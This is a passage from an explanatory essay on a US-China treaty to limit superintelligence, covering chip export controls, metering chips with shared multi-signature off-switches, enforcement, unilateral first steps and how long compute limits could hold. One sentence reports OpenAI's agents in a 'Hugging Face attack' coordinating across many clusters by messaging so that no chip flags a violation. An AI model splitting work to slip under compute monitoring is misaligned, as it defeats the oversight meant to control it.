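The two governments could do a lot about third countries, because together with a few allies they control most of the chip supply. Members of Aguirre's agreement would refuse advanced chips to outsiders and help those who joined, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb. This would work best in the first few years, because a country that had a large stock of chips, or could make its own, would have less reason to join.

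Private companies are easier to control than states, since they need electricity, customers and permission to build. Companies that could move abroad are exceptions, so Aguirre thinks a ban in one country isn't enough.

Models that already exist are a bigger gap. Thousands of people have copies of models that companies released for download, and no treaty can recall them. The most capable models are still private, but companies already use them to help develop their successors. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing AI while inspectors check that nobody is training new AI. If existing AI can do research, some permitted uses will speed up the work that members have banned.

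Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses this by restricting how much computation a connected system can do. But someone has to decide what counts as connected. A hundred clusters, each just below the limit, could cooperate by exchanging messages, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, and no chip would report a violation.

### Enforcement

Katzke and Futerman doubt that members of an agreement would often need to punish violations. They argue that in a trust dilemma, the prospect of a new race or a war may be enough to deter cheating. But a leader who thought his own scientists could control a superintelligence would have a reason to cheat, so the agreement would need some way to stop him.

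Sceptics doubt that democracies would respond to violations even with good evidence of them. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the process of arms control, and that it often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial counterexample, since American objections to it succeeded, though only after years. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more hopeful, finding that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

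A controlled chip could make part of the enforcement automatic, because the governor would only have to withhold permission. Nobody would have to send an army or first prove a violation to a hostile public. But Beijing would be unlikely to let Washington hold a switch that could turn off Chinese data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold there. This method carries a greater security risk than ordinary inspection, because a governor could cripple an economy in the middle of a crisis, while an inspector can only report what he sees.

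Aguirre suggests sharing control of the switch among several governors and requiring signatures from a minimum number of them. Suppose Washington, Beijing and the agency could each sign, and a data centre needed two signatures to keep running. Neither government could then turn off the other's machines unless the agency agreed, so both would care a great deal about who ran the agency.

Trade sanctions would come next, and finally sabotage or air strikes, which carry the same risks of escalation as deterrence by sabotage. Under an agreement, however, a strike would look less like the start of a war of conquest than it would under that kind of deterrence, because the target would have accepted the rule in advance and other countries would have seen the inspectors' evidence. It would still be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The most believable penalty against a superpower is that the other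 superpower starts building again.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't check what others possess, they might instead agree on how to behave, and respond to violations after the damage is done. This could work for cyberattacks or AI-guided drones, but it would make little sense for superintelligence, where the damage might leave no one able to respond.

### What one state could do first

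Aguirre has the United States take the riskiest first step by pausing before any other country has agreed to. American companies lead in AI and design most of the best chips, so Washington has more to offer than Beijing. Its pause would also be easy to reverse, whereas a government can't take back what a rival's inspectors have learned. The two governments would be sensible to start with steps that either could undo, and to leave the most revealing inspections until both had kept their promises for a while.

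Some steps would be worthwhile even if the other side never followed:

- Washington could require location and metering controls in every new AI chip. Chips sold without them will stay in use for years, so delay is expensive.
- Either government could register large training runs. China already has close control over its companies and could do this quickly.
- Either could keep the largest training clusters apart from military computers, which would make later inspections less dangerous.
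- Either could protect employees who report violations.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre calls for a publicly funded "Apollo project" for controllable AI. It would develop the chip controls, rewrite important software so that hackers couldn't break into it, and work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as an off-switch that always works. Researchers have done this for short programs but not for anything like a frontier model, and Aguirre admits the idea is very ambitious.

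Better timing might help as much as better technology. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to sign agreements with little monitoring. Rivals that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement but insist on intensive checks. The United States and China belong to the second group. Their current talks do not involve any limits, but they could work out technical details in case a new leader wants a deal.

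### How long the limits would have to hold

An agreement has to last until people know how to control a superintelligence, or decide never to build one. Aguirre expects the limits on computing to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and wants to use the time to study control. How much time they would buy depends on the limit and on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that building a superintelligence today would take 10²⁹ operations. This figure is invented, and the true one could be much higher or lower. If members never lowered the limit, it would stop working after roughly this many years:

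| Limit on training | Methods improve 2.5 times a year | Methods improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre) | 5 years | 11 years |
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's draft) | 13 years | 28 years |

Restricting research adds about as much time as lowering the limit a thousandfold, but inspectors would find it the hardest provision to check. In the most favourable case, the agreement would have to survive seven American presidential elections and probably at least one change of leader in Beijing. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew.
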